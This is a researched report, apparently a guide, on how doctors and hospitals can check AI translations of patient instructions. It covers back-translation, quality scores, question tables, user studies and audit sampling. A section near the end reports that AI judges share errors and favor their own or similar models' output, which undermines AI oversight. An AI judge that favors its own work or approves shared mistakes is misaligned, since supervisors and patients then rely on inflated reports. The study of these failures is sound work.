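Errors can disappear in a back-translation for several reasons. Somers explains that when the software of the time could not analyze a phrase, it translated word by word, and reversing that process brought back much the same words. A word that the software fails to translate also comes back unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a Czech translation that began with the English word "Promulgate", as did the back-translation. Other errors disappear because English lacks a distinction that the other language makes. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, points out that formal and informal forms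 of address both come back as "you".

Somers also tested whether back-translation could at least identify the best translation system. Five free online systems each translated four texts of about 100 sentences and then translated them back. Somers scored both steps with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.04, so a good round-trip score was practically no indication of a good first translation. Another automatic measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered far too weak to be useful.

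Those systems are long obsolete, and Somers warned that the automatic measures reward matching words even when a sentence makes no sense. Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea again with a newer kind of model and a measure that takes meaning into account. For single sentences translated from English into Czech, their best back-translation score correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. A doctor checking one discharge instruction is also judging a single sentence.

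Back-translation also favors literal translations. Karwacka cites the International Medical Interpreters Association, which advises against the method partly for this reason. A stiff, word-for-word translation comes back looking accurate, while a skillfully adapted phrase may come back looking wrong.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, may have seen this effect in questionnaires for surgical patients. After machine back-translation, GPT-4's translations matched the original English more closely (0.81 out of 1) than the official human translations did (0.76). Lu and colleagues suggest that the human versions scored lower because translators had adapted them to the local culture. The scores of about 0.95 that Anyaegbuna and colleagues reported for Haitian Creole and Spanish also came from back-translation, so they have the same weakness.

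When GPT-4 translated "I feel okay about myself" into Dutch and back into English, the result was "I feel good about myself". Nobody on Lu's team knew Dutch well enough to tell which of the two translations had changed the meaning. A doctor who spots a mismatch can't tell either, and needs a qualified reader of the language to find out.

### How training a back-translator can hide errors

These examples show that back-translation can miss errors, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires knowing where the errors are, so Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted 5,332 errors in the published translations of two farm machinery manuals, covering 24 languages. Each altered passage contained one error.

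Oksanen had a small open language model, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, translate the altered passages back into English, both before and after training on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. The training taught the model to turn each foreign-language passage into the official English one. A program then checked whether each planted error was still visible in the model's English translation.

| Planted error | Example | Visible before training | Visible after training |
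|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "30 hours" becomes "300 hours" | 97% | 93% |
| Unit | 85 Nm, a tightening torque, becomes 85 N | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 70% | 60% |
| Weakened obligation | "must" becomes "should" | 94% | 30% |
| Removed negation | "must not be connected" becomes "may be connected" | 85% | 66% |

The sixth type of error removed a condition, such as "after cleaning". The program could not judge these errors reliably, so Oksanen does not interpret that result. For the other five types together, the share of errors that were visible fell from 87% to 67%.

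The biggest change was in weakened obligations. The back-translation hid 3% of them before training and 62% after, by restoring the original "must". Most of the rest of the decline came from sentences too garbled to show either version. In one case, "must be collected and disposed of", an instruction about used oil in the English manual, was changed to "should" in the Estonian. The trained model translated it back as "must be collected and sent to a disposal company".

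Oksanen also compared a sample of 117 back-translations with the original and altered English, without knowing which version of the model had produced each one. The weakened obligation was visible in all nine relevant examples from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

Training taught the model the usual wording of manuals. The English manuals often use "must" where another language uses a plain command, so in 40% of the training passages with an English obligation, a faithful back-translation would have had no "must". The model learned to add one anyway. Its back-translations hid more weakened obligations in text that resembled its training manuals (71% to 73%) than in new text (37% to 49%), but even in new text they hid far more than the untrained model's did.

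Meanwhile, the model's standard quality scores improved. On the unaltered manuals, its score for similarity to the official English rose from 50.9 to 70.7 out of 100, and its score on COMET, a widely used measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. Someone choosing a back-translator by these scores would have picked the one that hid more errors. Most of the improvement came from passages similar to the training manuals. On new text, another AI model judged that 67.8% of the back-translations had the same meaning as the English, down from 80.5%.

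The study covers one manufacturer and one small model, and it used a program in place of the human reader. A larger model might hide fewer errors, or different ones. Still, training made weakened obligations harder to see in all 24 languages. The Seattle hospital's attempt to improve its translation engine with its own documents was sensible for producing translations. But using an engine adapted that way to translate back would be risky, because it might learn to reproduce the hospital's usual instructions instead of translating what is on the page.

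### What a clean back-translation is worth

The rate of hidden errors determines how much a doctor can conclude when a back-translation matches the original. Let *e* be the share of translations that contain an error, *h* the chance that back-translation hides an error, and *f* the chance that a correct translation causes a false alarm. A translation can look clean in two ways:

- It is wrong and the back-translation hides the error, which has a probability of *e* × *h*.
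- It is right and there is no false alarm, which has a probability of (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*).

The chance that a clean-looking translation is wrong is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

*eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of translations contain an error and 20% of correct ones cause a false alarm. For *h*, the table uses the shares of weakened obligations that Oksanen's model hid before and after training.

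| Out of 1,000 translations | *h* = 3% | *h* = 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but look clean | 3 | 62 |
| Right and look clean | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong and show a mismatch | 97 | 38 |
| Right but show a mismatch | 180 | 180 |
| Chance that a clean-looking translation is wrong | 0.4% | 7.9% |

Without any check, the chance of an error would be 10%. A clean result from the untrained model would reduce that to 0.4%. A clean result from the trained model would reduce it only to 7.9%, although the doctor would see the same match. If *h* reached 80%, a clean result would leave the chance of an error at 10%, because right and wrong translations would look clean equally often.

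With the untrained model, 277 of the 1,000 translations would show a mismatch, but only 97 of those would be wrong. A doctor who cannot read the translations would have to send all 277 to a translator or discard them.

The quality of the original translation also matters. In the Seattle test, 7% of the AI system's Spanish sections and 92% of its Somali sections had a clinically impactful error. If *h* were 3% and *f* 20% for both languages, a clean-looking Spanish section would be wrong about 0.3% of the time and a clean-looking Somali section about 30% of the time. Back-translation therefore can't make up for a system that is usually wrong.

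The formula assumes a single value of *h* for all errors, but Oksanen's results varied by error type. Errors in numbers mostly stayed visible even after training, so a matching dose is better evidence of a correct translation than a matching "must". The formula also assumes that the doctor notices every visible mismatch, and it doesn't show whether back-translations help people make better decisions.

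### A checker that reads both texts

A back-translator can hide an error because the supervisor sees only its English. Oksanen's other approach skips back-translation and has the same small model compare the original English with the translation. The model answers "Same meaning", or "Check" followed by a description of the difference.

Oksanen trained this checker on 17,295 examples from the same ten manuals. About half of the examples contained a planted error. The checker's detection rate on the test errors rose from 19% to 91%, and it caught 96% of weakened obligations. Oksanen thinks this is probably because the checker learned to report differences, while the back-translator learned to restore the expected English. But the two also learned from different data, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

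The checker was weaker on numbers (85%) and units (62%). In its training examples, numbers had been doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, but in the test they were often made ten times larger or smaller. When a number was ten times too small, the checker detected the error between 4% and 55% of the time, depending on the training run. It never detected a change from "Nm" to "N". In a hospital, a checker with the same weakness might miss a tenfold underdose.

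A simple program that compared the numbers and units in the two texts caught every planted error of those kinds. It also flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as a different way of separating thousands. The program and the checker together caught 97% of the errors, not counting removed conditions.

The checker did much worse on real text. Oksanen ran it on 500 unaltered passages from the published Finnish version of one manual, and it flagged 20. Only one of the 20 contained a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". In ten others, the checker treated "tulee", the ordinary Finnish word for an obligation, as "should". In the remaining nine, it reported a missing "not" where the Finnish expressed the same meaning another way.

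The 91% detection rate is compatible with the single correct alert in 20. Every passage in the detection test contained an error, while probably few of the published Finnish passages did, so false alarms could outnumber real finds even at a low false-alarm rate. Machine drafts with more errors would probably produce a higher share of correct alerts, but a hospital would have to measure that on its own documents. The planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because each was a small change to an otherwise sound translation.

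A doctor who knows no Finnish could not have picked out the one correct alert. Oksanen therefore proposes that the checker send its alerts to a competent translator, who would still review the other passages. Oksanen acknowledges that the translator may come to trust the "Same meaning" label and skim the passages with that label.

### Teach-back as a spoken round trip

Teach-back resembles spoken back-translation. The doctor explains the plan to the patient through an interpreter, and the patient then explains it back in their own words through the same interpreter.

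It is a weaker test of the interpreter. One person usually interprets in both directions and knows what the doctor originally said, so the translation back is neither independent nor blind. Suppose a doctor tells a Cuban mother to bring her son back if he seems intoxicated, and the interpreter says "intoxicado", wrongly thinking it means the same thing. To the mother, it means ill from something he ate or drank. She promises to return if he is "intoxicado", and the interpreter tells the doctor that she will return if he seems intoxicated. This matches the original instruction, so the doctor doesn't discover that she will be watching for the wrong symptoms.

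An interpreter may also repair the patient's answer, as Oksanen's trained model repaired the Estonian. If a patient says vaguely that she could stop the tablets, an interpreter who remembers the instruction may tell the doctor that she has to stop them.

Teach-back works better when the interpreter has misheard or misspoken but relays the answer faithfully. The mother whose interpreter told her to put amoxicillin in her child's ears might have repeated that instruction, and a faithful translation would have alerted the doctor.

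The 2022 interviews with clinicians cannot show how often teach-back catches a mistranslation. Two older experiments offer indirect evidence because they tested translations by whether readers could use them to answer questions or perform tasks.

Sinaiko and Brislin gave 68 Vietnamese airmen one of three translations of a helicopter manual and asked them ten questions about it. The airmen could consult the text as they answered. Their average scores for the three translations were 6.1, 4.3 and 2.6. A Vietnamese linguist had ranked the translations in the same order, and counting the errors in their back-translations gave the same order too. Specific questions can therefore distinguish better translations from worse ones. However, a linguist marked the airmen's answers, while a doctor usually depends on the interpreter to relay a patient's answers.

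Brislin's earlier research in Guam included a test that required no return translation. Thirty people assembled a picture from blue and green paper, half following English instructions and half following a translation into their own language. Nobody made more than one of eight possible errors. An observer could judge the picture without knowing the language of the instructions.

Doctors can apply both ideas. "How many tablets will you take, and how many hours apart?" is a better question than "Do you understand?" because a patient cannot answer it with a polite yes. It is even better to have the patient draw the dose into a syringe or mark the days on a calendar, which the doctor can check directly. The family doctor who had a Marshallese patient mime the instructions used the same principle.

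For a dangerous drug, the doctor could also call a second interpreter who has not heard the instructions and ask the patient to explain them again. This is closer to Brislin's procedure but requires another call. If the patient's answer is wrong, the doctor can repeat the instructions in simpler words and ask for another demonstration.

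## Automatic checks, and what supervisors do with them

A back-translation gives the doctor something to read, and other software can score a translation or point out likely errors. These aids are useful only if they help people make better decisions.

### Judging a translation without help

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied unaided judgment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. They asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, the visitor said whether the translation seemed correct, chose which of two photographs showed the place described, rated their confidence in that choice, and then learned whether the choice was right.

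The first and last translations were correct, and the two in between contained errors. Some visitors got awkward English that still matched the right photograph, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a string instrument in a display case. Others got smooth English that changed the meaning without affecting the choice. A third group got smooth English that led to the wrong photograph. For example, one Spanish message said that the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation, "Write letters and signs of many languages", suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of the lettering on a floor.

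The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well recognized all three kinds of error. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the awkward English but not the changes in meaning. The 63 who knew none did not rate any of the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, not even those with awkward English that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers were preparing the messages. The study had only about 20 of these visitors per kind of error, so it could have missed a modest difference. But visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation misled them, and they were no less confident when they did.

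Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations mainly because they could not check them, and less because they thought the translations were correct. Visitors misled by a translation were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but the comparison did not help people who could not read Spanish.

Earlier research that Xiao and colleagues cite suggests that people use smooth wording as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The museum visitors' willingness to use the software again is consistent with this, averaging 2.81 out of 5 after awkward but harmless translations, 2.90 after misleading ones, and 3.00 after smooth ones with harmless errors. The difference between the first two was not significant, so clumsy English put visitors off about as much as being sent to the wrong place. As AI translations become more fluent, readers will have fewer awkward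 sentences to alert them to errors, and the errors that remain will mostly be in sentences that read well.

The visitors, like the Chinese patient, could at least read the translation, whereas a doctor who knows no Chinese can't even tell whether a Chinese sentence is awkward.

### Turning a translation into a score

Quality estimation automatically scores a translation by using the source text and the translation, without a correct version for comparison. Developers usually start with a language model trained on many languages, which converts a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then train it further on translations that people have rated or corrected. Given a new source sentence and its translation, the trained model predicts how people would rate the translation.

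The score predicts general quality, so it doesn't directly measure the risk to a patient. A sentence with one wrong drug name may still score well if the rest of it is accurate.

The raw score also means little to a doctor. COMET-QE, the program Mehandru and colleagues used, gives scores between −1 and 1, with a positive score indicating better than average quality. They converted the scores into three labels, using cut-offs based on a bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations. The table compares the labels with the bilingual physicians' assessment of the 28 discharge sentences in the main experiment.

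| Score | What the label told the doctor | Adequate translations | Inadequate translations | At least moderate clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.101 | The meaning is consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.072 to 0.101 | The translation retains most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Below 0.072 | It preserves only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The labels are informative, since most translations with the top label were adequate and most of the others were not. But seven of the nine riskiest translations got one of the two reassuring labels. The middle label also covers a very narrow range of scores, so a tiny change in the score could move a sentence from "most of the meaning" to "only some".

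Programs of this kind need rated examples to train on, and these are scarce for many languages. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested a simplified version of such a program on English translations from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. The program ranked good and bad translations little better than chance. A general-purpose language model needs no such training, because a user can give it the original and the translation and ask for a mark out of 100. This worked much better on the Pali translations, although the results depended heavily on the model used.

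### Turning a translation into questions

A question table breaks the comparison into small parts. In the method that *AskQE* (2025) describes, a language model writes questions about the facts in the source. It answers each question once from the source and once from a back-translation of the output, and the user or a program compares the answers.

For the discharge instruction in which Coumadin became soybeans, the table might look like this:

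| Question | Answer from the English original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| What should the patient stop taking? | Coumadin | Soybeans |
| Until when? | Until a doctor has reviewed the test results | Until a doctor has reviewed the test results |

A program can also turn the table into a score by rating the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1 and averaging the ratings. Here one pair matches and the other doesn't, so the score is 0.5. If the instruction had been longer and the model had asked ten questions, nine of them with matching answers, the same error would have left a score of 0.9. The table is therefore more useful to a doctor than the average, because one wrong answer about a drug can matter more than nine right ones.

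The table also can't reveal an error in a detail that no question covers. Because the second set of answers comes from a back-translation, an error that doesn't appear in the back-translation won't appear in the table either.

### More confidence without better translations

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such aids help people write in a language they don't know. The 52 participants, nearly all native English speakers, filled in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example to make a special request to a hotel. They typed in English, saw the translation and could reword the English as often as they liked.

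The screen also showed various combinations of three aids: a back-translation, a list of English paraphrases, and red highlights on English words that the software flagged as possible causes of errors. When participants were satisfied, they rated their trust in the translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the quality of the 2,486 results.

Seeing a back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points but did not significantly improve the translations. Average confidence was 4.15 with a back-translation alone and 2.84 with highlights alone, though translation quality was nearly the same (4.24 and 4.13). Across the experiment, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

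Speed may also have affected participants' confidence. They trusted a small, fast Czech system as much as the larger system it was trained to imitate, although native speakers rated the larger system's translations higher.

Rewording the English sometimes improved the translation. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the software used the Czech word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. In another case, a participant changed "has expired" to "is out of date", and the translation got worse.

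The experiment is weaker evidence about dangerous errors. The translations averaged 4.19 out of 5 for quality, which left little room for improvement and probably few serious errors to catch. Participants were also trying to improve a message, whereas a doctor discharging a patient has to decide whether to hand over a translation at all.

### Scores and back-translations in the emergency department

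Mehandru and colleagues tested that decision with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Each physician judged the 28 discharge sentences first from the English and the Chinese alone, then again with an aid. Thirty physicians got the quality label, and the other 35 got a back-translation by Google Translate, which had also produced the Chinese. Each time, the physicians said whether they would give the translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to disregard lawsuits and regulations.

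The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. Each decision is scored as the person's confidence rating divided by 5, positive if the decision is correct and negative if it is wrong. The final score is the average over all decisions and ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a doctor judges three sentences:

- A correct decision with a confidence of 5 earns 1.
- A correct decision with a confidence of 2 earns 0.4.
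- A wrong decision with a confidence of 4 earns −0.8.

The total is 0.6, and the average is 0.2. The published results appear to be multiplied by 100, which would make this 20. If the doctor had been fully confident in the second decision as well, the average would have doubled to 0.4 with the same decisions. A higher score can therefore mean better decisions, better-placed confidence or both.

The quality labels raised the physicians' confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translations raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. For several dangerous sentences, however, back-translations helped more than the labels.

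| Sentence (shortened) | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a "clonazepam bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
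| A vasovagal response caused you to faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |

Nearly half of the physicians who saw only a label would have handed over the faulty instruction for the two antibiotics, doxycycline and Keflex. The label probably encouraged them, because it described the translation as retaining most of the meaning. Only one other translation of the 28 was rated as high risk, the one about the knee, and it had the same label. The epilepsy sentence had the lowest label, which fits the much higher share of physicians who withheld it.

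The labels helped most with adequate translations, and the back-translations helped most with inadequate ones. Part of the back-translation group's success may have come from general caution, because a doctor who refused every translation would also catch every error.

Physicians who had used the labels were more confident afterward about using their tool in practice (2.6 out of 5) than those who had used back-translations (1.6), even though the labels let more of the dangerous errors through. A hospital that chose between the two aids by asking its doctors which they trusted would probably have picked the labels.

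### Question tables compared with other aids

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids for judging translations. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbor. Each participant decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They made each decision alone, then again with one of the aids. Five bilingual judges considered half of the translations safe. The examples came from a dataset of human translations to which researchers had deliberately added errors.

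| Aid | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted accuracy | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 76.5% | 0.488 | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 0.388 | 7.2% |
| AI explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 0.353 | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 0.239 | 10.0% |

All the aids except highlights significantly improved accuracy. Judging from the published gains, participants made about 60% to 66% of their decisions correctly without help, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Similarities between English and Spanish words may have helped them. Question tables did significantly better than explanations and highlights, but the difference between question tables and back-translation was not significant. Each aid had only about 18 users.

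The last column shows what Ki and colleagues call over-reliance, which counts every case in which a participant was right at first and wrong after seeing the aid. This includes cases where someone decided against sharing a good translation, so the column doesn't show how often people accepted a bad one.

Explanations led participants to change more right answers to wrong ones than any other check did, yet participants rated them as helpful as question tables and back-translations (4.39 out of 5 for each). An explanation gives the user a verdict, and a user who can't read Spanish has no way to tell when the verdict is wrong. Back-translations and question tables leave the comparison to the user. Highlights helped little because they marked words in the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read.

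Participants were generally better at recognizing good translations than bad ones, even with most of the aids. The higher accuracy is encouraging, but an English speaker using a question table would still have made a wrong decision on nearly one translation in four.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Back-translation appears useless in one experiment, good at catching dangerous errors in another and helpful overall in a third. Much of the conflict arises because the teams measured different things. Zouhar et al. measured the quality of messages that people could rewrite, while Mehandru et al. and Ki et al. measured decisions about translations that people could only accept or reject. The physicians' result also depended on how confident they were.

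An average over all decisions can also improve while the worst errors get through. Suppose a hospital has 100 translations, of which 85 are good and 15 are bad, and it tries two aids:

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Good translations given to patients | 80 | 60 |
| Good translations withheld | 5 | 25 |
| Bad translations withheld | 6 | 14 |
| Bad translations given to patients | 9 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 74 |

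Aid A leads to more correct decisions, because most translations are good and it seldom causes a false alarm. But it lets through nine bad translations, compared with one for Aid B. Aid B is the better choice for discharge instructions if a translator can quickly review whatever the doctor withholds. If patients would otherwise go home with an English page, the 25 good translations that Aid B holds back are a serious drawback.

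The two experiments on decisions still produced different results on whether back-translation improves confidence-weighted accuracy, possibly because the errors came from different sources. In the physicians' experiment, Google Translate translated in both directions, so it could repeat its own errors when translating back. In the Spanish experiment, researchers planted the errors and Google Translate only translated the text back, which made it a more independent check. The languages, readers and texts also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

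Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. A doctor could withhold a translation if it scored low or if the back-translation showed a mismatch in a drug, dose or instruction. That should catch more errors than either check alone and raise more false alarms, but none of the three experiments tested such a rule with doctors. The experiments also used translation and scoring systems from 2024 or earlier. Newer checkers would probably perform better, though people who can't read the output may respond to them much the same way.

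### Choosing what a translator should review

A hospital could also use automatic checks to decide which translations a qualified reader should review first, without showing the checks to doctors. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues tested this at Heidelberg University Hospital in *Fluent but not fail-safe* (2026). They used the translation service DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English, and eight radiologists compared the translations with the originals, rated them and corrected them.

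Sixty-five percent of the radiologists' ratings were good or excellent, but some errors were serious. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. It also confused a joint within a finger or toe with one at the base of a toe.

The researchers tested the automatic checks on the 30 reports that all eight radiologists had reviewed. In the main test, a translation counted as needing review if at least one radiologist had rated it poor or unusable, which was true of 18 of the 30. The checks included standard measures of similarity to the corrected text, a version of COMET-QE, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, that read both texts and rated the translation.

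The researchers reported the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a check gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen translation that needs review than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the check ranks every translation needing review above all the others. The 18 translations that needed review and the 12 that didn't form 216 pairs. The checks scored between 0.51 and 0.65, so they ranked about 111 to 141 of these pairs correctly, compared with 108 on average for guessing.

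None of these results was significantly better than chance. The checks may still be useful, because 30 reports are too few to detect a moderate ability. The test was also unreliable, since the radiologists often disagreed in their ratings and a single low rating was enough for a report to count as needing review. Even the amount of text the radiologists had corrected was a poor guide to which reports met this definition.

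When the researchers required low ratings from at least two radiologists, only eight reports counted as needing review. The two language models did better under this criterion, with AUCs of 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.77 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4's 95% confidence interval was 0.60 to 0.96, so its true ability could be anything from slight to excellent.

Seibold and colleagues also built a program that marks passages within a report. They trained it on the radiologists' corrections to the other 280 reports and on artificial errors, such as a changed number or "left" changed to "right". They then tested it on 601 short, overlapping passages from the 30 shared reports. The program identified passages that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed with an AUC of 0.731.

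This number is higher than 0.65, but the tasks were different. The program had to find wording that most of the radiologists would change, which is a more consistent target than one radiologist's low rating. It had also learned from corrections by the same eight people, so it may partly have predicted their preferences in wording. The 601 passages came from 30 reports, so they provide less independent evidence than 601 unrelated passages would.

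Even so, marking passages is a sensible way to use an imperfect check. A translator with ten minutes for a long report can start with the marked lines. The marks would be much less useful to someone who can't read the report's language, as the highlights in the Spanish experiment were. Nobody has yet shown that the Heidelberg program makes reviewers faster or more accurate.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

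Like a back-translator, an automatic checker should be independent of the producer. If both have learned the same wrong term for a disease, the producer will use it and the checker will approve it. Adding more checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Two checkers that each miss 30% of serious errors would together miss 9% if their failures were unrelated, but 30% if they missed the same errors.

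AI models tend to fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests the problem may not go away as models improve.

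When one model grades another, it will mark these shared mistakes as correct, because it would have given the same wrong answers itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine AI judges it tested favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known answers, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make the judge independent.

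Asking several models and taking a vote has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three chatbots approve a translation, the second and third approvals may give a doctor little additional evidence that it is correct.

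The evidence is more mixed for translation, which none of these four studies covered. *FiRE* (2026) found that AI judges tended to prefer translations by earlier versions of themselves. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of classical languages, a judge that was part of the translation system scored that system's translations 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did. The paper attributes the gap to self-preference, although a judge that was more lenient in general would also give higher scores.

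However, *M-GATE* (2026) found little self-preference among three AI judges from different companies. It compared each judge's score with the average of the other two for the same translation, and only the Google judge noticeably favored its own company's models. This method can't detect a bias that all three judges share.

The risk is probably greatest in the languages where hospitals most need a reliable check. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that models favor their own output more in languages with little digital text. In those languages, each model uses a narrow set of phrases, so it can recognize its own output more easily. A hospital that uses one model both to translate into Somali and to check the translation would therefore take a bigger risk than if it did the same in Spanish.

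A stronger checker can help. In the Pali study, three mid-priced models translated 15,493 passages. Metzger then had two panels of models mark a sample of the translations out of 100, one made up of stronger models and the other of models similar to the translators. No model marked its own work. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, graded 500 translations for comparison. The stronger panel picked out translations with major errors with an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.789 for the similar panel. A reviewer who read only the fifth of these translations that the stronger panel marked lowest would have come across 74% of the major errors, compared with 56% using the similar panel's marks.

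Many of the 500 translations were chosen for their difficulty, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary work. The study also can't show whether the similar panel did worse because its models were worse at Pali or because they made the same mistakes as the translators. Both panels still did much better than chance, so a checker that shares some of the translator's weaknesses can help supervisors decide what to review first.

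Metzger deliberately chose translation models that were not the strongest available, which left stronger models to check their work. A hospital will usually want the strongest model to translate, so any model that checks the translation will be weaker or about equal. The hospital may do better with a different kind of check, such as the simple program that compares the numbers and units in the two texts, which is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

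Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's reliability for each combination of judge and model, using answers known to be correct. A hospital could do this with the translations that qualified readers already graded in its own tests, by counting how many of the serious errors in each language the checker approved.

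## Auditing a sample with qualified readers

A hospital's initial test of a translation system may no longer reflect its performance after doctors change how they write, the vendor replaces the model, or staff use the software for documents that nobody tested. In a spot audit, qualified readers grade a random sample of recent translations from daily use, and the hospital uses their grades to estimate how many of the others contain errors. A supervisor who reads none of the languages can still organize the audit and act on its results.

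### The procedure

1. **Define a reportable error.** Graders need a rule with examples. Under the rule that Martos and colleagues used, leaving out an instruction to take rescue medication counted as clinically impactful, but turning "lethargy" into "excessive sleeping" did not. When graders were unsure whether an error mattered, two pediatricians decided.
2. **Draw a random sample within each language and risk level.** Every translation in a group, such as Somali medication instructions, should have the same chance of selection. If staff choose the sample themselves, they may favor tidy documents. Martos and colleagues skipped repeated diagnoses to cover a wide range, which suited their comparison but means that their error rates may not match those of everything the hospital issued.
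3. **Hide who produced each item.** The hospital can mix in some professional translations and remove names and telltale formatting. This works only partly, because graders may recognize software by its style, as Martos and colleagues acknowledge.
4. **Have qualified readers grade each item against the original.** They should not have translated or reviewed it themselves.
5. **Estimate the error rate for each group**, along with the range of rates that the sample can't rule out.
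6. **Act at a threshold set beforehand.** The hospital might stop handing out unreviewed translations in any language that exceeds it. Managers who choose the threshold after seeing the results may pick one that the system passes.

US rules require many machine translations to be reviewed by a translator, so a hospital will often have both a draft and a corrected version. Auditors can grade the corrected version to measure the quality of what patients received, and the draft to see how much that quality depends on the translator. If the drafts get worse while the corrected versions stay good, translators are catching more errors than before and could miss some in a busy week.

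### How many translations to read

Suppose graders read a random sample of *n* translations and find no errors. If a share *p* of all translations contain an error, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For all but very small samples, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is therefore about 3% after 100 clean translations and about 1% after 300.

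The same formula gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one error. The last column assumes graders notice only 60% of errors, so a true rate of 1% looks like 0.6%.

| True error rate | Sample size if graders catch every error | Sample size if graders catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 70 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

With graders who catch 60% of errors, the upper limit after a clean sample also rises, from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

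One error in a sample shows that the error rate isn't zero, but it gives a poor estimate of that rate. If graders found one error in 42 translations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 12.6%.

The hospital must also decide what counts as one item. If 7% of sections contain an error and errors are independent, an instruction with four sections has about a 25% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.93⁴), close to the 24% that graders found for the AI system's Spanish instructions in Seattle. Managers should therefore see the rate per document as well as the rate per section. The formulas assume independent items, so the sections should come from many documents, because twenty sections from one badly written instruction may all have the same problem.

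### A hospital with four languages

Suppose a hospital translates 10,000 sections of discharge instructions in three months, 90% of them into Spanish, and its software has the error rates that Martos and colleagues measured for AI translation. The hospital draws one random sample of 200 sections from all four languages together.

| Language | Sections translated | Error rate | Sections with an error | Expected number in the sample | Expected errors in the sample |
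|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9,000 | 7% | 630 | 180 | 12.6 |
| Vietnamese | 300 | 41% | 123 | 6 | 2.5 |
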